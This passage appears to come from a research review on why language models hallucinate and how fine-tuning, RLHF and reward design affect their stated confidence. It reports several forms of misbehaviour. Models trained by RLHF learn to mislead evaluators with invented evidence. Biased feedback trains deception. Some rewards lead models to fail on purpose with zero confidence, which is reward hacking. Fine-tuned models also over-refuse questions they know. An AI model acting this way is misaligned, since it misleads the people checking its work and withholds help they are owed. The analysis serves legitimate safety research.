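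Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that when a model can't connect training questions to anything it knows, it can still reduce its loss by learning one blind guess for all of them, based on how often each answer tends to be correct. It later falls back on that guess whenever a question is unfamiliar. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

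They also fine-tuned the model on three versions of a trivia set. When every question had its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" as their answer, the model abstained more as new questions became less familiar. The third version had just as many "I don't know" answers but assigned them at random, and the model still abstained sometimes, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. So to teach a model to hedge when it doesn't know, the examples of hedging have to be on questions that this model can't answer, and human writers can't tell which those are.

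Unlike a trivia answer, one answer in real fine-tuning data can contain dozens of claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took 3,468 ordinary conversation openings with human-written answers and split each answer into separate claims. Another model wrote five questions about each factual claim. Qwen3 4B, the model they planned to train, answered each question twice. A claim stayed if Qwen recalled it on at least two of the questions and contradicted it on no more than two. The other model then rewrote each answer without the failed claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

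The researchers asked for biographies of 500 people and checked the factual claims against Wikipedia. Only about a fifth of the claims failed, but removing them had a large effect.

| Training data | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Only claims the model could recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while supported claims halved. Nearly all the refusals were on subjects about which the ordinary fine-tuned model had made things up, although on a second test set the model also refused to answer about some well-known subjects. Becker and colleagues also tried the much simpler method of training the model on its own answers, since these should contain only what it knows. This didn't help, because those answers include the model's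 mistakes.

### "I don't know" data made for one model

Developers can find out what a model knows by testing it, even if demonstrators can't tell. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten responses from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of about 87,000 trivia questions. A program checked whether each response contained the correct answer, which agrees with human grading about 90% of the time. If all ten were right, the question counted as known, and one of those responses became the training target. For every other question, the target was a sentence saying the model wasn't sure of the answer.

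Cheng and colleagues tried several ways of using this data and measured the share of test questions that the model answered correctly or rightly declined. The table also shows the score for a model that declined every question, which follows from the share of questions labelled unknown.

| Method | Answered correctly, trivia | Rightly declined, trivia | Total, trivia | Total, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
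| Declining everything | 0% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 75.4% |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the data | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| Picking the best of ten answers with a reward model | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuning on data from all thresholds | 27.4% | 48.6% | 75.9% | 72.3% |

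On trivia, every kind of training beat the simple instruction, but fine-tuning alone made the model far too cautious. It declined more than 40% of the questions it knew, and these refusals covered 19.2% of all the test questions. Training on pairs of answers reduced this problem. Each pair ranked a right answer above "I don't know" if the model knew the answer, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer if it didn't.

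Cheng and colleagues tested whether the skill carried over to Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. They count the result as successful generalisation because the trained models again improved on prompting, but none did as well as a model that declines every question would have. This is partly because the labels count a question as unknown even if the model gets it right nine times out of ten, so declining it improves the score. A lower threshold would produce a more helpful model that makes more mistakes. At any threshold, the data teaches the model when to decline but doesn't teach it to express 60% confidence differently from 95%.

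The labels also need to come from the model being trained. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama on labels made for two other models, Mistral and Baichuan, the trivia total fell from 74.8% to 69.0% and 61.9%. Those labels contained more "I don't know" answers, which accounts for at least some of the loss. A developer therefore has to repeat the test for each new model, and further training can change what the model knows after the labels are made.

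Gekhman and colleagues tried relabelling too. When they replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all the questions, its wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and its right answers from 43% to about 36%. Long training no longer reduced its accuracy, presumably because the model no longer had new facts to learn. For many uses, the drop in wrong answers is worth the smaller loss of right ones. But the researchers needed an answer key and a great many samples from the model to identify which facts it knew, and the people who wrote the original answers didn't help with this.

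### Why ratings should help, and why they teach slowly

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem that demonstrators don't know what the model knows. The model writes its own answer and someone judges it, so the feedback depends on what the model can do. Goldberg argues that a habit of inventing answers should earn low scores over time. But a model that never says "I don't know" is never rewarded for saying it, so developers first have to demonstrate the phrase. In his talk, Schulman likewise proposed using demonstrations to teach the model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

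Kang and colleagues showed that this can work on trivia and multiple-choice questions. They gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, but abstained when they deducted nothing for it.

ChatGPT was trained with reinforcement learning, yet users found invented answers within days of its release at the end of November 2022. In a public discussion that December, AI researchers gave an explanation that still holds up well. Pretraining gives a model a strong tendency to make things up, and fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts strengthens it. In principle, reinforcement learning could then teach calibrated confidence with a proper scoring rule, or with an approximation such as a heavy penalty for false statements and a light one for "I don't know". But this reward is noisy, so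 learning from it takes many more examples than learning a simple rule of behaviour. Raters also make mistakes, especially on complex subjects.

Requests for instructions on stealing cars resemble each other, so a model can learn to refuse them from their wording alone. But two questions about minor poets can look just as similar when the model knows the answer to only one, so it can't learn from the wording which one to decline.

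Even a perfect grader would give a noisy signal. Suppose a model is right on 80% of some group of questions, and its stated confidence is scored by squared error. Stating 90% gives an error 0.03 lower than stating 80% when the answer is right, but 0.17 higher when it is wrong. On average, stating 80% is better by only 0.01, while the difference on a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.08. The model therefore needs many answers to learn that 80% is better.

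### How much feedback would it take?

A rater's choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser, learned from about 20,000 comparisons, which together carry at most 2.5 kilobytes. GPT-3, the model WebGPT was built on, learned from about 300 billion tokens in pretraining, or 15 million for every comparison.

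In practice, a rater's choice between two answers conveys less than the maximum of one bit. If we can predict the choice with 90% confidence, seeing it adds only 0.47 bits on average. If raters pick the truer answer three times in four and otherwise err at random, each choice carries at most 0.19 bits about which answer is truer. Raters also respond to tone, length and usefulness, so only part of the information in their choices is about truth.

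Graded answers are a more direct source of evidence about calibration, but they are slow to add up as well. Suppose a model claims an accuracy of p₀ and its true accuracy is p₁. To detect the difference, the number of graded answers we need is roughly

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If a model's stated confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 80%, n is 86. If its stated confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 90%, n is 108. So telling 80% from 90% takes about 100 graded answers, and telling 85% from 90% takes about three times as many.

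If a model had to learn its accuracy separately for 1,000 subjects at five levels of confidence, it would need around 500,000 graded answers. With 20,000, it could cover 40 subjects.

But what a model learns from one question changes how it responds to others. If it already has an internal signal that rises and falls with its accuracy, it only has to learn to put that signal into words. Kumaran and colleagues, for instance, needed only 1,000 graded questions to rescale GPT-4o's confidences. The 100 answers are better seen as the number needed for each separate correction, so the total depends on how many separate corrections a model needs. One correction may work for all the questions on which weak recall shows up in the same way. Where a model confidently recalls something false, though, little carries over from other questions, and it may have to learn its weak spots subject by subject.

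That uncertainty makes it hard to say how much human feedback would be enough. One participant in the December 2022 discussion guessed that about 100 times more would be plenty for the models of the time if the rewards were well designed, but called this wild speculation. A hundred times WebGPT's 20,000 comparisons would be 2 million, or one for every 150,000 tokens of GPT-3's pretraining. The cost might not rise a hundredfold, since most of it was for researchers' time and computing. The participant also thought developers should care more about the quality of feedback than the quantity.

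### What a ranking leaves out

As The Decoder reported, Schulman noted that OpenAI's reward model learned from rankings, which show which answer is better but not by how much. More comparisons would not supply that margin, which a model needs in order to decide when to abstain.

Suppose a right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 3, and abstaining earns *a* points. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (3 + *a*)/5. If *a* is 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 60% sure. If *a* is −2.9, it should answer whenever it is more than 2% sure. In both cases, a right answer ranks above abstaining, which ranks above a wrong answer. A rater who always follows this order gives the same rankings either way, so the rankings don't determine whether the model should be cautious or reckless.

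A reward model estimates how much better one answer is than another from how consistently people prefer it. But people might all prefer a correct date to a slightly wrong one, and a correct drug dose to a dangerous one. Their consistency shows how easy the comparison was, which is a poor guide to how much a mistake matters.

Ratings are even less informative for long answers, which tend to mix true and false statements. A rater gives one verdict on the whole answer, and that verdict doesn't identify which part earned it. Schulman's extreme example was a single mistake in 100 lines of code.

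### Scarce feedback and biased feedback

Collecting more ratings averages out raters' random mistakes, but not the mistakes they share. Suppose people can't check a certain kind of claim, and 60% of them prefer a confident false answer to an honest "I don't know". A developer can estimate that percentage to within about 10 points from 100 comparisons, and to within about 1 point from 10,000. But a reward model trained on the larger dataset will still score the false answer higher.

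This kind of error also does more damage, because plenty of biased feedback teaches a model to say whatever gets past the raters, which amounts to training it to deceive them. A model with too little feedback guesses from what it learned in pretraining. In 2022 biased feedback probably accounted for a minority of ChatGPT's fabrications, but its share should grow as feedback becomes less scarce and as models take on questions that raters can't check.

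Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. Human approval stands in for truth, and the reward model stands in for human approval. Lambert explains in a course on RLHF that training against a proxy typically improves performance on the real objective at first and then worsens it. The usual penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model limits the damage, but it also holds back improvements in calibration because it applies equally to every kind of change.

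### Automatic grading since 2022

Feedback is now much less scarce for questions with known answers. In 2023, Goldberg expected language models to take over the grading, since they learn well from examples how to compare an answer with a reference text. Cheng and colleagues soon had nearly 900,000 graded answers from ten samples per question, over 40 times the number of comparisons collected for WebGPT. Gekhman and colleagues ran the model more than 15 million times to sort their questions into known and unknown. That is several times the 2 million comparisons implied by the 100-fold guess in the 2022 discussion, and each answer was marked right or wrong, which a comparison doesn't do.

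Automatic grading of long answers took longer to become practical. Kang and colleagues had an automatic system that checked the individual facts in a biography, but it was too slow and expensive to use throughout reinforcement learning. They instead trained a reward model on its verdicts. This brought back the problem of a grader with gaps in its own knowledge, since an ordinary reward model overrated claims about unfamiliar subjects. By 2026, Becker and colleagues could use a small commercial model for the claim-by-claim work on their training data.

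Automatic graders have biases that more data does not remove. A program that looks for the reference answer in the model's reply will reject a correct answer that is worded differently. If this happens often in one subject, the model learns to abstain on things it knows. Agreement with human graders is about 90% on trivia but just over 80% on Natural Questions. For the many chatbot questions that have no reference answer, developers still depend on someone's judgement of what sounds right.

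## Does human feedback make models overconfident?

Raters can't check everything, so some wrong answers pass as right. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how this inflates confidence. Suppose a language model is right with probability p, and raters accept all its right answers but catch only a share d of its wrong ones. A confident answer then wins their approval with probability

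p + (1 − p)(1 − d)

With p = 0.6 and d = 0.5, this comes to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If developers used a proper scoring rule to compare the model's confidence with the raters' verdicts, the model would score best by stating 80%, although only 60% of its answers are right. Collecting more ratings wouldn't correct this or any other mistake that raters share.

The excess confidence is (1 − p)(1 − d), so it is largest when the model is least accurate. With d still at 0.5, a model that is right 90% of the time would learn to state 95% confidence, and one that is right 20% of the time would learn to state 60%. The formula treats d as fixed, but reinforcement learning changes the answers raters see and may make errors harder to catch.

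### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how many of a model's errors people caught before and after RLHF. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choice. They then trained it further with one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage as they did so.

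RLHF barely changed how often the model was right, but approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the reward model for arguments and by 9.4 with the Chatbot Arena one. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. In the formula, the reward model for arguments lowered d from 0.59 to 0.35, which at p = 0.6 would raise approval from 76% to 86% with no gain in accuracy. Evaluators' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF with this reward model, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

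The trained model defended its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. A parallel programming experiment had a similar result. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests, yet the share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points after the model was trained. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

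The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for these evaluators to read in the three minutes they had. In the programming experiment, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this automatic check because the students tended to write only two or three simple tests. Both models were small. The study is good evidence that training against a weak check can make errors harder to spot, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a current chatbot with better-equipped raters.

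### Reward models that favour high numbers

A model's stated confidence can also rise simply because the reward model gives higher scores to answers that state higher confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) using RewardBench, a set of prompts each paired with a better and a worse answer. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random confidence score to each answer, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10).

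When two copies of the same answer differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, for both better and worse answers. When the researchers gave the better answer a low score and the worse answer a high one, the reward models chose the worse answer far more often than they had without the scores. All the reward models tested had this bias, to varying degrees. It was weaker, but still present, without the instruction that explained the scale.

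Reward model training data rarely includes stated confidence scores, so the bias probably comes from a more general preference for assertive answers. Leng and colleagues propose two ways to correct it that work with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and don't require an answer key.

PPO-M changes the reward model. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, each with a high and a low confidence score attached, the researchers train the reward model further with the loss

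loss = −log σ(r(a, high) − r(a, low)) − log σ(r(b, low) − r(b, high))

The first half of the loss trains the reward model to score good answers higher when they come with high confidence, and the second half trains it to score bad answers higher when they come with low confidence. The loss has no term comparing a with b, because the reward model has already learned to do that.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, obtains a score s for what remains, and compares s with a running average m of recent scores. With the stated confidence c on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

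reward = s + 2(s − m)(c − 0.5)

Suppose m is 2. An answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 4 with full stated confidence and 2 with none. An answer that scores 1 gets 0 with full confidence and 2 with none. Because the reward is linear in c, stating 100% maximizes the expected reward whenever the expected score is even slightly above average. The formula is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and enough training on it should push confidence to the extremes.

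The table shows the ECE of Llama 3 8B on six tasks when it answered without reasoning first. Ordinary PPO training included no requests for confidence. The "PPO, asked" column shows the results of training with the same reward model, but with a request for confidence in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, as in PPO-M and PPO-C. The averages give each task equal weight.

| Task | SFT | PPO | PPO, asked | PPO-M | PPO-C |
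|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Common sense | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Professional exams | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| School maths | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| Average ECE | 0.426 | 0.411 | 0.459 | 0.375 | 0.334 |
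| Average AUROC | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.506 | 0.556 | 0.542 |
| Average accuracy | 51.5% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 54.4% | 53.6% |

Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO left models worse calibrated than SFT did, but ECE was lower after PPO than after SFT on four of the six tasks, partly because accuracy rose. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, average confidence was 94% after SFT, and ordinary PPO raised it only to 95%.

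The damage is much clearer when the model has to state its confidence during training. Average confidence then rises to nearly 100%, and AUROC drops to 0.51, so the stated confidence is almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. PPO-M differs from this version only in its reward model, so comparing the two provides the study's best evidence that biased reward models cause overconfidence.

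Both repairs lowered ECE on every task compared with ordinary PPO, with little effect on accuracy or conversation quality. They improved discrimination much less. On the questions about misconceptions, the most common confidence score was 10 for the PPO model and 9 for the PPO-M model. PPO-M was right 90% of the time on the science questions, so a model with that accuracy would look well calibrated there if it always stated 9 out of 10. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from a more suitable usual score.

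The same idea worked better with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. When Leng and colleagues added the PPO-M loss to DPO and let Mistral 7B reason first, its ECE on school maths fell from 0.418 to 0.189 and its AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718. This was the study's largest gain in discrimination, and it suggests that the model had usable information that its stated confidence had not reflected.

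### Why maximising reward sharpens probabilities

Reinforcement learning can also distort token probabilities, even if nobody asks the model for its confidence. Suppose the only plausible answers to a question are A, with a 60% chance of being right, and B, with 40%. Pretraining's logarithmic loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. But if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, a model that answers A with probability q and B otherwise earns 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) on average, which is highest when it always answers A (q = 1).

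The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps q below 1. With a penalty of weight β, each answer's probability under the best policy is proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). At β = 0.1, A's lead of 0.2 in expected reward multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, raising its probability from 60% to 92%. Any reward would have this effect, so RLHF would sharpen a model's probabilities even if raters never made a mistake.

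Xie and colleagues make this argument about PPO, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. To test the argument, they trained Qwen3 4B in three ways on the same data, for 1,600 steps each. GRPO's rewards came from an answer key, so the experiment concerns reward maximisation in general and involved no human feedback.

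| Further training of Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the paper's abstract says that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement in ECE to higher accuracy. Qwen3 had also gone through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so its probabilities were already sharp. The experiment is therefore a better test of how to repair a sharpened model than of how much damage reinforcement learning does to a model that has not been through it.

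The sharpening is easiest to see on trivia, where the researchers sorted answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the original Qwen3, average confidence was 1.000 in each of the top six groups, though accuracy across those groups rose from 45% to 94%. After GRPO, average confidence jumped from 0.01 to 0.96 between two neighbouring groups with accuracies of 44% and 67%. The reward encouraged this jump by giving the model a point for correctly judging whether its own answer was right, so the best policy was a firm "Yes" whenever the chance was above 50% and a firm "No" below it.

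SFT used the same judgements with the logarithmic loss, and confidence in the top six groups then rose from 0.46 to 0.94 as accuracy rose from 44% to 98%. For maths and trivia, Xie and colleagues trained the model on its own correct answers, which preserved its way of reasoning. Maths accuracy, initially 92.5%, fell to 83.1% when the model was trained on the original dataset's answers but rose to 94.6% when it was trained on its own. To learn to judge itself, the model trained on a mixture of its right and wrong answers.

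Graded confidence is useful when a system has to decide whether to look something up. Xie and colleagues let the model consult documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the original model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. The SFT model's rate rose from 2% to 84%. By looking up 58% of the questions, it got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

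### Undoing the damage with one number

Before any of this work, Kadavath and colleagues had tried a much cheaper repair. Their model had gone through RLHF to make it helpful and harmless, and its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were badly overconfident. They adjusted its temperature, a number T that divides the logarithms of the probabilities before the model rescales them. For a question with two options, a probability p becomes

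p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards an even split. At T = 2.5, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.71, and 0.99 becomes 0.86. That single setting largely fixed the model's calibration on three sets of questions. Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment, and warn that heavier reinforcement learning might cause distortions that changing the temperature can't fix.

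In the formula for sharpening, reinforcement learning adds reward/β to the logarithm of each answer's probability, and temperature divides that logarithm. A single temperature can therefore undo the change only if differences in reward are proportional to the original differences in log-probability. This may be roughly true when people tend to prefer answers that the model already gave a higher probability. It fails when they prefer an unlikely answer because it sounds better.

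*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how well calibrated LLaMA 7B's token probabilities were on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and multiple-choice exam questions. Instruction tuning, which is SFT on examples of following instructions, generally made calibration worse, and longer training made it worse still. Three rounds of RLHF afterwards did not significantly increase ECE further.

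On this evidence, some of the overconfidence that people blame on RLHF may come from the SFT before it. Leng and colleagues' data fit that view, since stated confidence averaged an estimated 94% before PPO began. But in Zhu and colleagues' RLHF, GPT-4 ranked the answers instead of people. Their RLHF also trained only a small set of added weights, a method that had limited the harm from instruction tuning, so training all the weights might have done more harm.

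Other before-and-after comparisons found more harm. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) report in *Just Ask for Calibration* that RLHF generally made the token probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that RLHF can harm calibration.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with mistakes

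A deliberately bad reward should do more damage than ordinary feedback, which has mixed effects. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to be sycophantic, agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The prompts contained a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for expressing certainty.

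Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 exam questions, expected calibration error was 0.097 for the original model and 0.103 after sycophancy training, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). A control model given supervised fine-tuning on correct trivia answers scored 0.099. Sahoo suggests that the model was resistant to the training, since it had already corrected the planted wrong answer in two of three sampled prompts before training began. The training was also short, at only 750 steps.

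The measurement may also have missed the effect. The reward was for confident wording, but Sahoo measured the probabilities of the options A to D on questions with no planted answer. A model could learn to sound certain and agree with users while those probabilities stayed about the same. The result is mild evidence that option probabilities are robust, but it doesn't show how the confidence expressed in the model's wording changed.

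Sahoo also tried to correct the models' probabilities using 200 graded questions and matrix scaling, which is more flexible than temperature scaling and can change which option a model ranks first. On the other 800 questions, the sycophantic model's ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042 and the original model's fell from 0.101 to 0.060, so the sycophantic model ended up better calibrated than the original. The control model did slightly better still, at 0.037, but a gap of 0.005 on 800 questions is too small to support Sahoo's interpretation of it as a sign of lasting damage.

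### When stated confidence does better

Tian and colleagues found that the confidence a chatbot states was often a better guide than its intrinsic confidence, although Leng and colleagues' results might suggest ignoring stated confidence. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat questions about trivia, science and common misconceptions. To estimate intrinsic confidence, they sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that matched the most common one. They also asked each model to state a probability for its answer, or for each of several guesses.

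The table gives ECE for the two OpenAI models. Tian and colleagues define ECE slightly differently from the other studies, so their figures can be compared only with each other.

| Model and questions | Agreement among samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, misconceptions | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
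| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in every row. Asking for four guesses usually helped further, perhaps because it made the model consider alternatives. Reasoning step by step before answering did not help. The advantage was less consistent for Llama, and Claude 1 was worse at stating its confidence than the OpenAI models.

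Better calibration didn't always mean better discrimination. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the models would be if they answered only their most confident questions. On trivia, agreement among samples worked slightly better than a single stated probability for GPT-4, and clearly better for Llama. Stated confidence had its largest advantage on questions about misconceptions, where a model's samples can all contain the same popular error.

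These results are consistent with Leng and colleagues' finding. Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in finished chatbots, whereas Leng and colleagues compared the same measure before and after training. RLHF can inflate stated confidence and still leave it closer to the model's actual accuracy than agreement among samples is, if RLHF inflates that agreement even more. Sharpening would have this effect, because a model that gives one answer a probability of 92% will repeat it in most samples, even if the answer has a 60% chance of being right.

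### Lost, or only distorted?

After training on human feedback, token probabilities still seem to carry most of their information about which answers are correct. In the original Qwen3, the top six groups of trivia answers all had an average confidence of 1.000, but accuracy still rose from one group to the next. The groups' confidence differed by too little to show at three decimal places. Rescaling can widen such differences again, as a single temperature did for Kadavath and colleagues' model. One exception is Xie and colleagues' experiment, where DPO lowered AUROC on school maths from 0.773 to 0.629, which rescaling can't undo.

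Stated confidence is more fragile because the model can only give a whole number from 0 to 10. Once it answers "10" to everything, no rescaling can recover which answers it was less sure of. The model may still hold that information internally, as the improvement with DPO on school maths suggests, but developers then have to retrain it or measure its confidence another way.

A harder problem arises when raters are better at catching errors in some subjects than in others. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time in history, where raters catch 90% of its errors, and 40% of the time in law, where they catch 30%. By the formula at the start of this section, raters approve its confident answers 64% of the time in history and 82% in law. This feedback teaches the model to be more confident in law, where it is less reliable. PPO-M and PPO-C would not correct this, since both rely on the same preferences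 to determine which answers are good, and adjusting confidence with a single temperature would still leave the model more confident in law than in history. The developer would need a separate check on which answers are true.

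## Can a reward make honest confidence the best policy?

With an answer key for maths problems or a set of tests for a program, developers can check a model's answers without relying on what raters find convincing. But a reliable check doesn't by itself make the model honest about its confidence. That also depends largely on how many points each outcome earns.

### Why guessing pays

Under RLVR's usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, even a wild guess earns more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs a model might have about the correct answer. Letting the model search for documents doesn't change the result, because a guess still earns more on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful. Vague answers earn nothing either, so a model that knows only that someone's birthday is in autumn scores higher on average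 by guessing "September 30" than by saying "autumn".

Tests create the same incentive, since developers use them to compare models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions may result in a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer that contains invented facts. On most of these tests, a model that abstains when uncertain will score lower than a model with the same knowledge that always guesses.

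The remedy is to charge for mistakes. With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a loss of L points for a wrong answer, answering pays only above a confidence of L/(1 + L), as explained earlier. To put this threshold at a chosen level t, the penalty has to be

L = t/(1 − t)

With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses an average of 0.6 points and so should abstain.

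Several national exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this and told candidates the rule. Kalai and colleagues want ordinary AI tests to do the same by stating the threshold in the instructions, which makes the test an open-rubric evaluation. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers less readily scores best when the penalty is heavy, and one that answers more readily scores best when it is light. If the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every setting by adjusting how readily it answers.

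A threshold rewards a model only for judging whether its chance of being right is above or below that threshold. At t = 0.75, a model should answer whether it is 76% or 99% sure. To train the model to report that difference, the reward has to depend on the confidence it states.

### A reward for being right and honest

Damani and colleagues built a reward of this kind by subtracting the Brier score from the usual point for correctness. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It receives 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. When the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

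p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

In the final form, any gap between q and p lowers the average reward by (p − q)², so honest confidence is best. An honest model earns p² on average, which grows with p, so it should also pick the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.7, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40. Switching to an answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn at most 0.16.

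RLCR gives a model no reason to abstain, because even an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.0025 if the model reports that confidence honestly, compared with zero for abstaining. When Damani and colleagues asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the RLCR model invented a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" and stated 25% confidence. A model trained with ordinary RLVR named a different wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR answer is more useful, but only to someone who knows to ignore answers given with 25% confidence.

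### When a deliberate mistake pays better

Rewarding calibration alone would give a model no reason to answer correctly. If the reward is just minus the Brier score, a model that honestly states its probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average. This reaches its maximum of zero when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so any model can earn the maximum by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained for accuracy. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00.

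Adding a point for correctness doesn't always prevent this. Suppose the calibration part is the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, so that the model receives 1 + ln q if it is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Honest confidence is still the best choice for any given answer, and it earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

on average. This is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. A surely wrong answer at zero confidence earns exactly 0, so the model does better by failing on purpose than by making an honest attempt. At p = 0.5, for instance, the chance of being right is worth 0.50 points, but the log score costs 0.69.

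The table shows what an honest attempt earns on average under five rewards. In every column, a deliberate mistake at zero confidence earns 0, so a negative entry means the model would earn more by failing on purpose.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Minus Brier score only | Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
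| 10% | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
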